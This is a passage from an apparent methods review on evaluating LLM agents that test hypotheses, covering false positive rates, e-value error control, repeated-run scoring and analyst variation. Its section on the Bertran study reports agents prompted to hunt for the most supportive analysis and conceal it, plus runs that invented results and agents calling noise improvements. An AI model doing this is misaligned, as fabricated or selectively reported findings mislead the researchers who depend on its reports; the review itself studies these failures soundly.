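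*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured false positives in newer models. Each simulated dataset contained 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, and the agent had to decide whether its own forecasting model would predict later returns better than their historical average. In 110 datasets, no predictor was related to the returns. In another 80, one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns.

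For comparison, Liu ran an ordinary regression test on each of the eight predictors and on the average return over the previous year, and corrected for running nine tests. Without a correction, eight independent tests of unrelated predictors would give at least one significant result 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

| | Yes, no signal | Yes, weak signal | Yes with 5% rule, no signal | Yes with 5% rule, weak signal |
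|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

The figures for Sol and Terra without the rule come from a second set of runs. In the first set, their false positive rates were 16% and 44%.

Opus found the weak signal more often than the ordinary test did, but it also reported a signal far more often when the data contained none. Liu therefore relaxed the test until its false positive rate matched each agent's. With the rates matched, none of the three commercial agents clearly beat the test, and Qwen3-32B did much worse.

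The original instructions set no significance level, so the agents chose their own standard of evidence. For the last two columns, Liu added a sentence telling the agent to answer yes only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model it had tried. False positives almost disappeared, but Sol and Terra also lost most of their detections. Both became stricter than the instruction required, since an ordinary test with a false positive rate of only 1% would still detect about 25% of the weak signals. An evaluator therefore needs datasets with a known signal as well as datasets without one.

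He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, isolated the effect of trying several analyses on the same data. They took real outcomes from commercial and other databases, assigned an imaginary treatment at random, and gave eleven LLMs 240 experiments each. Over ten rounds, the model could change which background variables it adjusted for, and it saw the estimated effect each time. The final result was significant in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results.

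In another version, He and colleagues released the data in ten batches, and the model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. The false positive rate fell to 6.8%. They then reran these analyses on the complete data and picked the most significant one, and the rate rose to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model. The excess false positives therefore come from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. These rates are much lower than those in Liu's experiment, perhaps because the models could vary only the adjustment, while Liu's agents could also choose among eight predictors.

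### Stated confidence

False positives would do less harm if agents gave them low confidence. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, a second instance of GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed each finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a higher score. The rank correlation between this estimate and the share of the other runs that did score higher was 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data. A perfect ordering would give 1, and no relationship would give 0.

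This question was difficult because the reviewer could not run any analyses and had to compare one score with others it had not seen. Its poor estimates don't prove that an agent would be equally bad at judging whether its own verdict is right. Liu's experiment is a closer test of that. The agents stated the probability that their model would beat the historical average, and Liu checked these forecasts against 360 later months.

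| After a yes verdict | Average stated probability | Share of models that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

All four agents were overconfident. A model that uses a real but weak signal can still lose over 360 months, but a well-calibrated agent's probabilities would account for that. The exact probabilities added almost no information beyond the verdicts. Without the 5% rule, the commercial agents answered yes exactly when their stated probability was at least 0.5, and predicting success from both the probability and the verdict, rather than the verdict alone, improved the Brier score by at most 0.005.

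### Building error control into the agent

Liu's extra sentence left the agents to work out how to account for several tests. POPPER, an agent presented in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses a formula instead.

POPPER breaks a hypothesis into a series of tests. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune signal interleukin-2, one test is whether the gene's activity correlates with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. One LLM proposes the test and another checks that it is relevant, meaning that the test should find nothing if the main hypothesis is false. A third writes the code and returns a p-value. The software converts each p-value into an e-value:

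e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published example matches κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5 / √p. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values must therefore be rare, and a value of 20 or more can occur at most one time in 20. If each new e-value has this property whatever the earlier results were, the product has it too. POPPER multiplies the e-values and answers yes as soon as the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. Here is an example with α = 0.05, so the threshold is 20:

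| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.89 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 11.41 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 25.52 |

An agent can stop testing and report that a hypothesis is supported even when the data contain no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate well above 5%, whereas e-values allow researchers to stop or continue whenever they like.

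This freedom reduces power. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20, and any p-value above 0.25 reduces the product. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, gives a combined p-value of about 0.002 for the four tests above, while the e-values give only an upper bound of 1 / 25.52, or about 0.04. But Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody used the results to decide when to stop.

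The published ZAP70 example has one discrepancy. Its three completed tests have p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, which convert to e-values with a product of about 61, but the paper reports 30.78. Counting a fourth test, which failed to run, as p = 1 would halve the product and give the reported figure. According to the paper's description of the method, however, failed tests are only recorded. Both products exceed the threshold of 10 used in these experiments, so the verdict is the same.

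Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset. They aimed for a rate of at most 10% and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their main model. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate followed by the power, which here means the share of true hypotheses that got a yes. DiscoveryBench contains published hypotheses from six fields, and the other two sets concern genes that regulate immune signals.

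| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| ReAct, no error control | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

The formula controls errors only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false positive rate on the interleukin-2 set was 78%. In one false positive, the agent looked up the gene RAB39A in a type of cell that may not produce interleukin-2, and converted a stored score into a tiny p-value. Shuffling a column of stored scores doesn't remove the high ones, so an agent that looks them up can still find apparent evidence.

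Each test must also add new evidence. If an agent ran the same test four times and got p = 0.04 each time, the product would be 2.5⁴ = 39, although the last three runs added no evidence. POPPER tries to avoid this by rejecting redundant tests and by showing only descriptions of the data to the LLM that designs the tests. Redundancy is much harder to avoid when all the tests use the same 60 heart patients, as they would for many VERITAS hypotheses.

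A product below the threshold, like any other non-significant result, does not by itself refute the hypothesis. POPPER's instructions still require the answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. POPPER missed between 36% and 42% of the true hypotheses in the table above. An evaluator who uses three verdicts should count non-significant results as inconclusive unless a separate analysis, such as an equivalence test, rules out effects large enough to matter.

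### False positives that lead to more experiments

When an agent plans its own research, one false positive can determine what it does next. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 119 runs in which agents trained language models or designed chips. For two of the three benchmarks, they could compare the agent's interpretation of an experiment with the logged result.

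In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, only 16% of the results that LLM agents read as improvements had beaten the run's previous best. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so many apparent gains were noise. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a gain that was not real.

In the chip design tasks, 29% of the improvements the agent claimed were real, and 31% of the experiments on which it gave no verdict also produced real improvements. The agent's claims therefore carried no information about whether the design had improved. Shi and colleagues count an improvement as real only if it beats the best earlier result in the run, so a claim would presumably count as false if the design beat only its immediate predecessor.

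Shuffling doesn't suit this kind of work, but rerunning an unchanged configuration also produces data that contain no effect. Any difference between the two runs is noise, so an agent that calls it an improvement has produced a false positive.

### What shuffling cannot test

Shuffling removes the relationships that make real data misleading, along with the effect. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but doctors give it mostly to older patients, who recover less often:

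| | Older patients who recover | Younger patients who recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 treated (80 older, 20 younger) | 40% | 40 points more (80%) | 48% |
| 100 untreated (20 older, 80 younger) | 40% | 40 points more (80%) | 72% |

An agent that ignores age will find a 24-point difference (p ≈ 0.0005) and conclude that the treatment is harmful. If the evaluator shuffles the recovery column, both groups recover about 60% of the time, and the same agent correctly finds no effect. A low false positive rate on shuffled data is therefore no evidence that an agent can handle confounding.

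The test misses biased measurement in the same way. If the image model draws the heart too small on scans from one hospital, and most of the patients come from that hospital, the real data will show a false difference that disappears after shuffling. An agent that tests the wrong variable, such as ejection fraction instead of strain, will also find nothing after shuffling.

Shuffling also hides the mistake of treating repeated measurements as independent. The chimpanzee dataset has 84 nut-cracking sessions. If many of them come from the same few animals, an agent that counts them as 84 separate animals will be overconfident on the real data. This overconfidence doesn't show up on the shuffled data because shuffling the sessions mixes the animals together.

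An evaluator can test for these errors by simulating many datasets like the one in the table, where the correct answer is known to be no effect. The evaluator can also plant defects in real data, as the DISCERN benchmark of Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues does with confounders and misleading tools. Agents earned a perfect score in only 34.2% of the DISCERN evaluations that asked them to verify an analysis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* recommends, as a further check, having agents look for experiments that could prove the claim false.

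## Repeating runs: consistency, voting and margins of error

An agent can return different verdicts on the same hypothesis and data, even with the same prompt, model and settings. In Liu's experiment on investment returns, each agent analyzed 40 of the simulated datasets three times. Two runs on the same dataset disagreed 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times on only 30% of the datasets, hardly more than the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. A score from one run per hypothesis therefore depends partly on chance, and repeating the runs shows how much.

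### Scores for repeated runs

Suppose an agent tests a true hypothesis ten times and answers yes seven times, no twice and inconclusive once. Different ways of scoring these runs give very different results.

| Measure | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Run-level accuracy | Share of runs with the right verdict | 70% |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common verdict is right | right |
| Agreement rate | Chance that two of the runs give the same verdict | 49% |
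| pass@3 | Chance that at least one of three runs is right | 99% |
| All-correct rate for three runs | Chance that all three are right | 29% |

If c of the m runs are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the last two measures are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all-correct rate = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat these two as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do. The all-correct rate often appears in papers as pass^k, which is easy to confuse with pass@k. For the agreement rate, let n_v be the number of runs that gave verdict v:

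agreement rate = sum over verdicts of n_v(n_v − 1) / (m(m − 1))

The evaluator averages each measure over all the hypotheses. The agreement rate doesn't need an answer key, so a researcher can also calculate it for a new question.

### Why pass@k misleads

The pass@k measure comes from programming, where one success is often enough because a programmer can test five versions of a function written by a model and keep the one that passes. Cui and Alexander (2026) point out in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* that in data analysis, one run that reaches a particular conclusion does not settle the matter. A researcher who gets two yes verdicts and one no has no test to show which verdict is right.

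With only two possible answers, guessing scores very high on pass@k. A coin toss is right at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). On P-Bench, Miao and colleagues ran each model three times per task. They don't report the share of tasks where all three runs were correct, but the two scores they do report put bounds on it.

| Model and tasks | Single run | At least one of three right | All three right |
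|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, easy | 92.9% | 95.6% | 87–92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 48.1% | 86.2% | 0–29% |
| GPT-5.4, hard | 58.3% | 68.0% | 39–53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 37.4% | 71.2% | 0–20% |

On easy tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scores almost exactly what a coin toss would. On hard tasks, it has a higher pass@3 score than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 is far more likely to be right in any single run. GPT-5.4 gains little from extra attempts because it tends to fail the same tasks every time.

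Some of GPT-OSS-120B's failures may be runs without a readable answer, which count as wrong on P-Bench. A user would notice those and try again, so part of the improvement could be useful in practice. The scores don't separate these runs from wrong conclusions.

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be just as wide for newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run accuracy but second on the share of tasks completed correctly in all 20 runs (46.89%), just behind Claude Opus 5 (47.53%).

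### Two hypotheses with 100 runs each

Stoffl and colleagues ran the local version of VERITAS 100 times on each of two hypotheses. One was the simple cardiac comparison of ejection fraction, and the other was the hypothesis about the MGMT gene and survival, which requires a model with several variables. The answer key for both is "supported".

| | Ejection fraction | MGMT and survival |
|---|---|---|
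| Completed runs | 95 | 68 |
| Verdict accuracy | 100% | 37.7% |
| Evidence accuracy | 95% | 20% |
| Most common verdict | yes (95 of 100 runs) | yes (26 of 100 runs) |
| Median p-value | 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.050 |
| Middle half of p-values | 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.034 to 0.70 |
| Middle half of effect sizes | −6.26 to −1.00 | 0.71 to 1.24 |

Every completed run on the cardiac hypothesis reached the right verdict, but the runs did not all do the same analysis. Their p-values and effect sizes seem to form two clusters, probably because some runs used a Welch t-test and others used a rank test. On these data, a Welch t-test gives p = 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ and d = −6.15, as in the run described at the start. The effect size for a rank test is the rank-biserial correlation, which is −1.00 when every patient has a lower value than every healthy person. With 30 people in each group and no overlap, the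 usual approximation for the rank test gives p = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹, the same as the upper figure in the table. At least a quarter of the runs therefore seem to have used a rank test.

Both tests are reasonable here, so this variation is harmless. However, an evaluator should record the test along with the effect size, because an average of −6.15 and −1.00 would be meaningless.

The five runs that never finished are a more likely reason for the 95% evidence accuracy than the one Stoffl and colleagues give. They say that small differences in the power calculation caused five runs to get the label "underpowered", but their rule uses power only when a result is not significant, and these results were highly significant.

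The word "majority" makes the results for the MGMT hypothesis sound much better than they are. An accuracy of 37.7% with 26 correct "yes" verdicts implies that 69 runs returned a verdict, and the other 31 runs returned none. The remaining 43 verdicts were "no" or "inconclusive", so one of those answers came up at least 22 times and "yes" won by at most four runs. The agreement rate among the 69 verdicts was about 33%, which is what choosing at random among three equally likely answers would give.

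Stoffl and colleagues note that the majority verdict "remains correct", but a repeat of the experiment could easily have a different winner. The main benchmark has ten runs per hypothesis, and about seven of them would reach a verdict on a hypothesis like this. If "no" and "inconclusive" are about equally common, "yes" would win outright only about 35% of the time. It did win in the actual ten runs, and the local team got full credit.

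### A vote with a minimum share

A better rule would accept a verdict only if it reaches a minimum share of all runs, including unfinished ones, and would otherwise record "no stable answer". Eight out of ten runs is a reasonable minimum. The next table shows how often two agents would get a stable answer under different rules. One agent answers yes or no at random, and the other gives the right verdict in 80% of its runs.

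| Rule | Random agent, either answer | 80% agent, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 75% | 97% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 11% | 68% |
| At least 16 of 20 | 1% | 63% |

The stricter rule rejects most random answers but leaves the better agent without a stable answer on about a third of hypotheses. Doubling the number of runs nearly eliminates the random answers, while leaving the better agent without a stable answer only slightly more often. Applying the eight-in-ten rule as a share of runs would uphold the cardiac verdict but not the MGMT verdict.

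The evaluator should report "no stable answer" separately from "inconclusive". An inconclusive verdict is a claim about the data, for example that the sample is too small. A split vote shows that the agent is inconsistent, and it can happen even when the data support a clear answer, as the MGMT data do. If split votes counted as "inconclusive", an erratic agent would get credit on every underpowered hypothesis.

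### Where runs diverge

Cui and Alexander looked at how the differences arise. They used 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with 3,718 records. The task was to combine the files, identify people reappointed to the same position, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with two styles of prompt and four temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

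The code usually ran and produced tables in the right format, but the results varied even within one combination. The estimated slopes differed in size and sometimes in sign, and they clustered instead of spreading evenly. Most of the variation came from preparing the data, and much less came from the regression step. The models sorted tied records differently, so different appointments counted as first, and they handled missing organisation names in different ways.

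Most attempts still found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few produced t-statistics large enough to support the opposite conclusion. The study covers one task, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output, so an agent that can inspect and correct its work might do better. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that use tools. Over ten runs on each of 19 tasks, the sequence of tools was more consistent (a score of 0.87) than details such as search queries and date formats (0.69). An evaluator who compares only the written plans could therefore miss the choices that change the result.

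### Temperature zero

Setting a model's temperature to zero does not reliably make its runs agree. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable next word, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. But rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and every later word depends on it.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on 500 software tasks and showed that a small early difference between runs can change the result. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and ended with a broken program, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Depending on the agent and settings, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed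 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow this range, and it lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

VERITAS uses a default temperature of 0.2. When Stoffl and colleagues set it to zero for the local models, evidence accuracy fell from 36.7% to 27.7% on the brain tumour hypotheses but barely changed on the heart hypotheses. Overall verdict accuracy rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.6%. They suggest that complex hypotheses benefit from more varied attempts at the code. The evidence for this is thin, because the 9-point drop is 27 runs out of 300 and could come from three hypotheses going from nearly always right to never right. Raising the temperature for most of the agents' roles also lowered evidence accuracy on brain tumours, to 32.3%. The ablation results don't show whether runs agreed more often at zero.

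Even if temperature zero made every run identical, it would only hide the uncertainty in the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance at the normal temperature was 60%, and always gets it wrong if that chance was 40%. The runs all agree, but the average score is no more precise than with one run per question at the normal temperature, and further runs can't make it more precise.

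### Consistent errors

Agreement between runs is not evidence that their shared verdict is right. The four VERITAS runs that mistakenly adjusted for tumour grade all gave the same wrong verdict, and more runs would probably have repeated the mistake.

Voting can only correct errors that vary from run to run. In VERITAS it mostly makes up for crashes.

| | Finished runs | All runs | Majority vote |
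|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 75.6% | 81.4% |
| VERITAS, local models | 71.4% | 58.8% | 71.2% |

For both teams, the majority vote scores well above the accuracy over all runs but about the same as the accuracy over finished runs. Voting makes up for runs that returned nothing but has almost no overall effect on wrong verdicts. It can also lower accuracy, as it does from 65.5% to 61.0% for the single GPT-5.2 model that follows VERITAS's phases. On some hypotheses, the right verdict must have been in the minority.

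### How many observations there are

Ten runs on each of 64 hypotheses make 640 runs, but they are not 640 independent observations. If an agent always makes the same mistake on a hypothesis, the second run adds no information about how it would do on a different hypothesis. The uncertainty in an average score has two parts, which Miller separates as follows:

variance of the average = (variance between hypotheses + variance between runs / K) / N

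N is the number of hypotheses and K is the number of runs on each. The variance between hypotheses comes from some being harder than others. The variance between runs is how much the score for a single hypothesis changes from one run to the next. Increasing K reduces only the error that comes from variance between runs.

Liu estimated the split for the agents on investment returns. Differences between runs on the same dataset accounted for 26% of the variance in a single verdict for Claude Opus 5.5, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. The rest came from differences between datasets. If VERITAS's scores had the same split as Opus's verdicts, its 640 runs would be worth:

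640 / (1 + 9 × 0.74) = about 84 independent observations

Treating runs as independent makes a score look far more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

The "±" in a results table can also cause confusion. Miao and colleagues report GPT-5.4's score on hard tasks as 58.3 ± 0.9, where 0.9 is the standard deviation over three runs of the same 222 tasks. It measures how much the score varies when those tasks are rerun. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points if the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks beyond those 222.

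### The margin of error for VERITAS

The majority vote gives one result per hypothesis, so it avoids counting the same hypothesis ten times. The GPT-5.2 team got 48 of 59 testable hypotheses right, or 81%. The Wilson interval, which Liu also uses, works well for shares based on small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 48/59, n = 59 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 89%.

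Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the hypotheses are independent. Several VERITAS hypotheses are reversed versions of others and use the same measurements. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test. All 59 hypotheses also come from two datasets, so the interval applies to similar hypotheses about these heart scans and brain tumours. Accuracy on a third dataset could easily fall outside it.

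### Comparing two agents

The best baseline by majority vote, a single script that starts from the outlines, got 45 of the 59 hypotheses right (76.3%), three fewer than VERITAS.

When two agents test the same hypotheses, the evaluator should compare their results one hypothesis at a time. McNemar's test uses only the hypotheses that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which agent is better. It checks whether one agent is right on more of these than chance would explain.

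| Only VERITAS right | Only the baseline right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The first two rows show possible ways to get a lead of three hypotheses, and neither is close to significant. The first row is the most favourable case for VERITAS, but it is unlikely because the baseline had the higher run-level accuracy on the heart hypotheses. The third row shows that VERITAS would have needed a lead of at least six to reach significance, even if it had never lost a hypothesis to the baseline. Stoffl and colleagues don't report the baselines' results for individual hypotheses, but anyone could use the released run files to run the test on the actual results.

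A majority vote treats a 6–4 split the same as a 10–0 one. To use all the runs, the evaluator can calculate each agent's share of correct runs on each hypothesis, subtract one agent's share from the other's, and average the differences. The standard error is:

standard error = standard deviation of the N differences / √N

Pairing helps because agents tend to find the same hypotheses hard. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula in the same paper gives one half.)

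The evaluator can also get an interval by resampling. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compares two prompts on 60 biology problems with three runs each. It averages the three runs for each problem, takes the difference between the prompts, and draws 60 problems at random with replacement, 10,000 times. Each draw needs to take whole problems, with all their runs, because drawing individual runs would wrongly treat runs of the same problem as independent.

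It is also a good idea to alternate the runs of the agents being compared. Liu did this when testing a new instruction on Sol and Terra, because OpenAI supplied both under undated names and could have changed the models between batches.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If a new hypothesis required no more resources than a new run, adding hypotheses would always be better. The next table compares different ways to divide 600 runs, using Miller's example, in which difficulty is spread evenly and the variance between runs is twice the variance between hypotheses.

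| Hypotheses | Runs on each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | ±4.0 points |
| 200 | 3 | ±5.2 points |
| 60 | 10 | ±8.0 points |
| 20 | 30 | ±13.1 points |

But a hypothesis with a checked answer key takes hours of expert work, while a VERITAS run on local models takes a few minutes. Taking both costs into account, the number of runs that gives the most precise average is:

K = √((variance between runs / variance between hypotheses) × (cost of a hypothesis / cost of a run))

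In Miller's example, K is √(2 × 50) = 10 if a hypothesis costs 50 times as much as a run, and 4 if it costs eight times as much. An agent whose verdicts rarely change needs fewer runs.

The evaluator should also work out in advance how small a lead the test set can detect. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that does this calculation. If exactly one of two agents is right on 20% of hypotheses, detecting a 5-point lead with a power of 0.80 would require about 620 hypotheses, more than ten times as many as VERITAS has.

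Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500 coding tasks, nine passes per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 are needed for a 1-point improvement. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply to whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks. How well we can tell whether it would also be better on new tasks depends on the number of tasks tested.

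For a set the size of VERITAS, it is sensible to run every hypothesis about five times, then add runs where the verdicts disagree. The extra runs should serve only to show whether those hypotheses have a stable answer. Each hypothesis should keep the same weight in the average score however many runs it gets, or the hardest ones will count the most.

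## When the verdict depends on the prompt, the model or the analysis chosen

A hypothesis stated in ordinary language can usually be tested in more than one way. For example, to test the claim that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, an analyst has to decide how to group skin tones, whether to adjust for a player's position, and how to allow for each referee appearing in the data many times. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 research teams tested this claim on the same dataset. According to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), 20 teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds.

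Studies like this are rare because they take so much work. A similar one in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). With hypothesis-testing agents, such studies take little work, and the researcher can change one thing at a time, such as the model or the wording of the prompt.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analysts

Bertran and colleagues gave agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis. The first was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. The third was a set of US election surveys, used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. The prompt fixed the estimand (the exact quantity to estimate) and left every other choice to the agent. The researchers ran four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku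 4.5 and two Qwen3 models), each under five personas.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Do so at any cost and keep quiet about it in the report | 57% |

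With the strong confirmation-seeking persona, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher than with the negative persona on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Most of that difference came from the two prompts that ordered a search. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was true or false made a modest difference.

The auditor was another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%). It removed runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty, and it caught many of the specification searches. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Bertran and colleagues don't say whether the 34 to 66 points refer to all runs or only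 to those that passed.

Even the runs that passed the audit produced different results. On the election surveys, they differed in the direction of the effect as well as its size. An auditor that sees one run at a time can judge whether that analysis is acceptable, but not whether another acceptable analysis would have given a different answer. The auditor also missed some plain mistakes. In just under 1% of runs, the agent confused the direction of the effect with the direction of the hypothesis, and Bertran and colleagues had to correct those verdicts by checking the sign. Sonnet's own runs had the lowest rejection rate of the four models (18%), which might reflect better work or lenient judging, though Sonnet did reject nearly half of its own confirmation-seeking runs.

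### Which choices change the result

Gao and Xiao asked 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, to test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund between 2015 and 2024. For each hypothesis, they looked for the one choice that best explained why the agents' estimates differed.

| Subject of the hypothesis | Most important choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
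| Trading volume | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | Logarithm or original units | 88% |
| How far a trade moves the price | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | Logarithm or original units | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| What traders earn from the gap in prices | How to weight trades | 14% |

The 95% is less alarming than it looks because the agents disagreed about what "volume" means. Agents that counted dollars found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true if the price of a share goes up, and within each group the estimates were almost identical. The market efficiency result is more troubling because it depended on a choice that few readers of a final report would notice. Among agents that used the same measure, those that took absolute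 values found a median increase of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the signs found a decrease of 0.6%.

An evaluator has to read the code to find such choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that does this with LLMs and a human reviewer. It extracts every decision from each script, merges decisions that do the same thing, and groups rival options into "forks". Two options are rivals if a competent analyst couldn't use both in the same script. Balaji and colleagues applied the tool to 204 of the football analyses that Bertran and colleagues had collected from Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 by human teams.

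They call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and the analyses really split over it. To measure the split, they use the effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each option)

A fork that divides analyses 50–50 has 2 effective options, while a 90–10 fork has only 1.2. Seventeen forks met the cut-off of 1.5. Of these, the choice of how to calculate standard errors affected the verdict most, which changes the p-value but not the estimate. The analysts' choices at 36 forks explained about 29% of the variation in verdicts on held-out data but only 8% of the variation in odds ratios. Many of the opposing verdicts in this dataset therefore probably came from different calculations of uncertainty rather than different estimated effects.

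Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. A fixed checklist also misses choices. When Bertran and colleagues sorted the same agents' decisions using a list of 21 types, a third fit none of them.

### Are agents more alike than people?

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested the worry that AI will make everyone's research the same. They used a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the runs with 20 of the human teams.

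| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity of two models | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Used all available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Similarity here is the number of decisions that two statistical models share, divided by the number that appear in either. Codex fit about as many models as the human teams, but its models were much more alike, although Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it matches the teams' diversity. Claude Code tried three times as many models as the humans and varied them as much, though like Codex it used a narrower set of countries. The estimates from all three groups were mostly similar, and the most common result was no significant effect.

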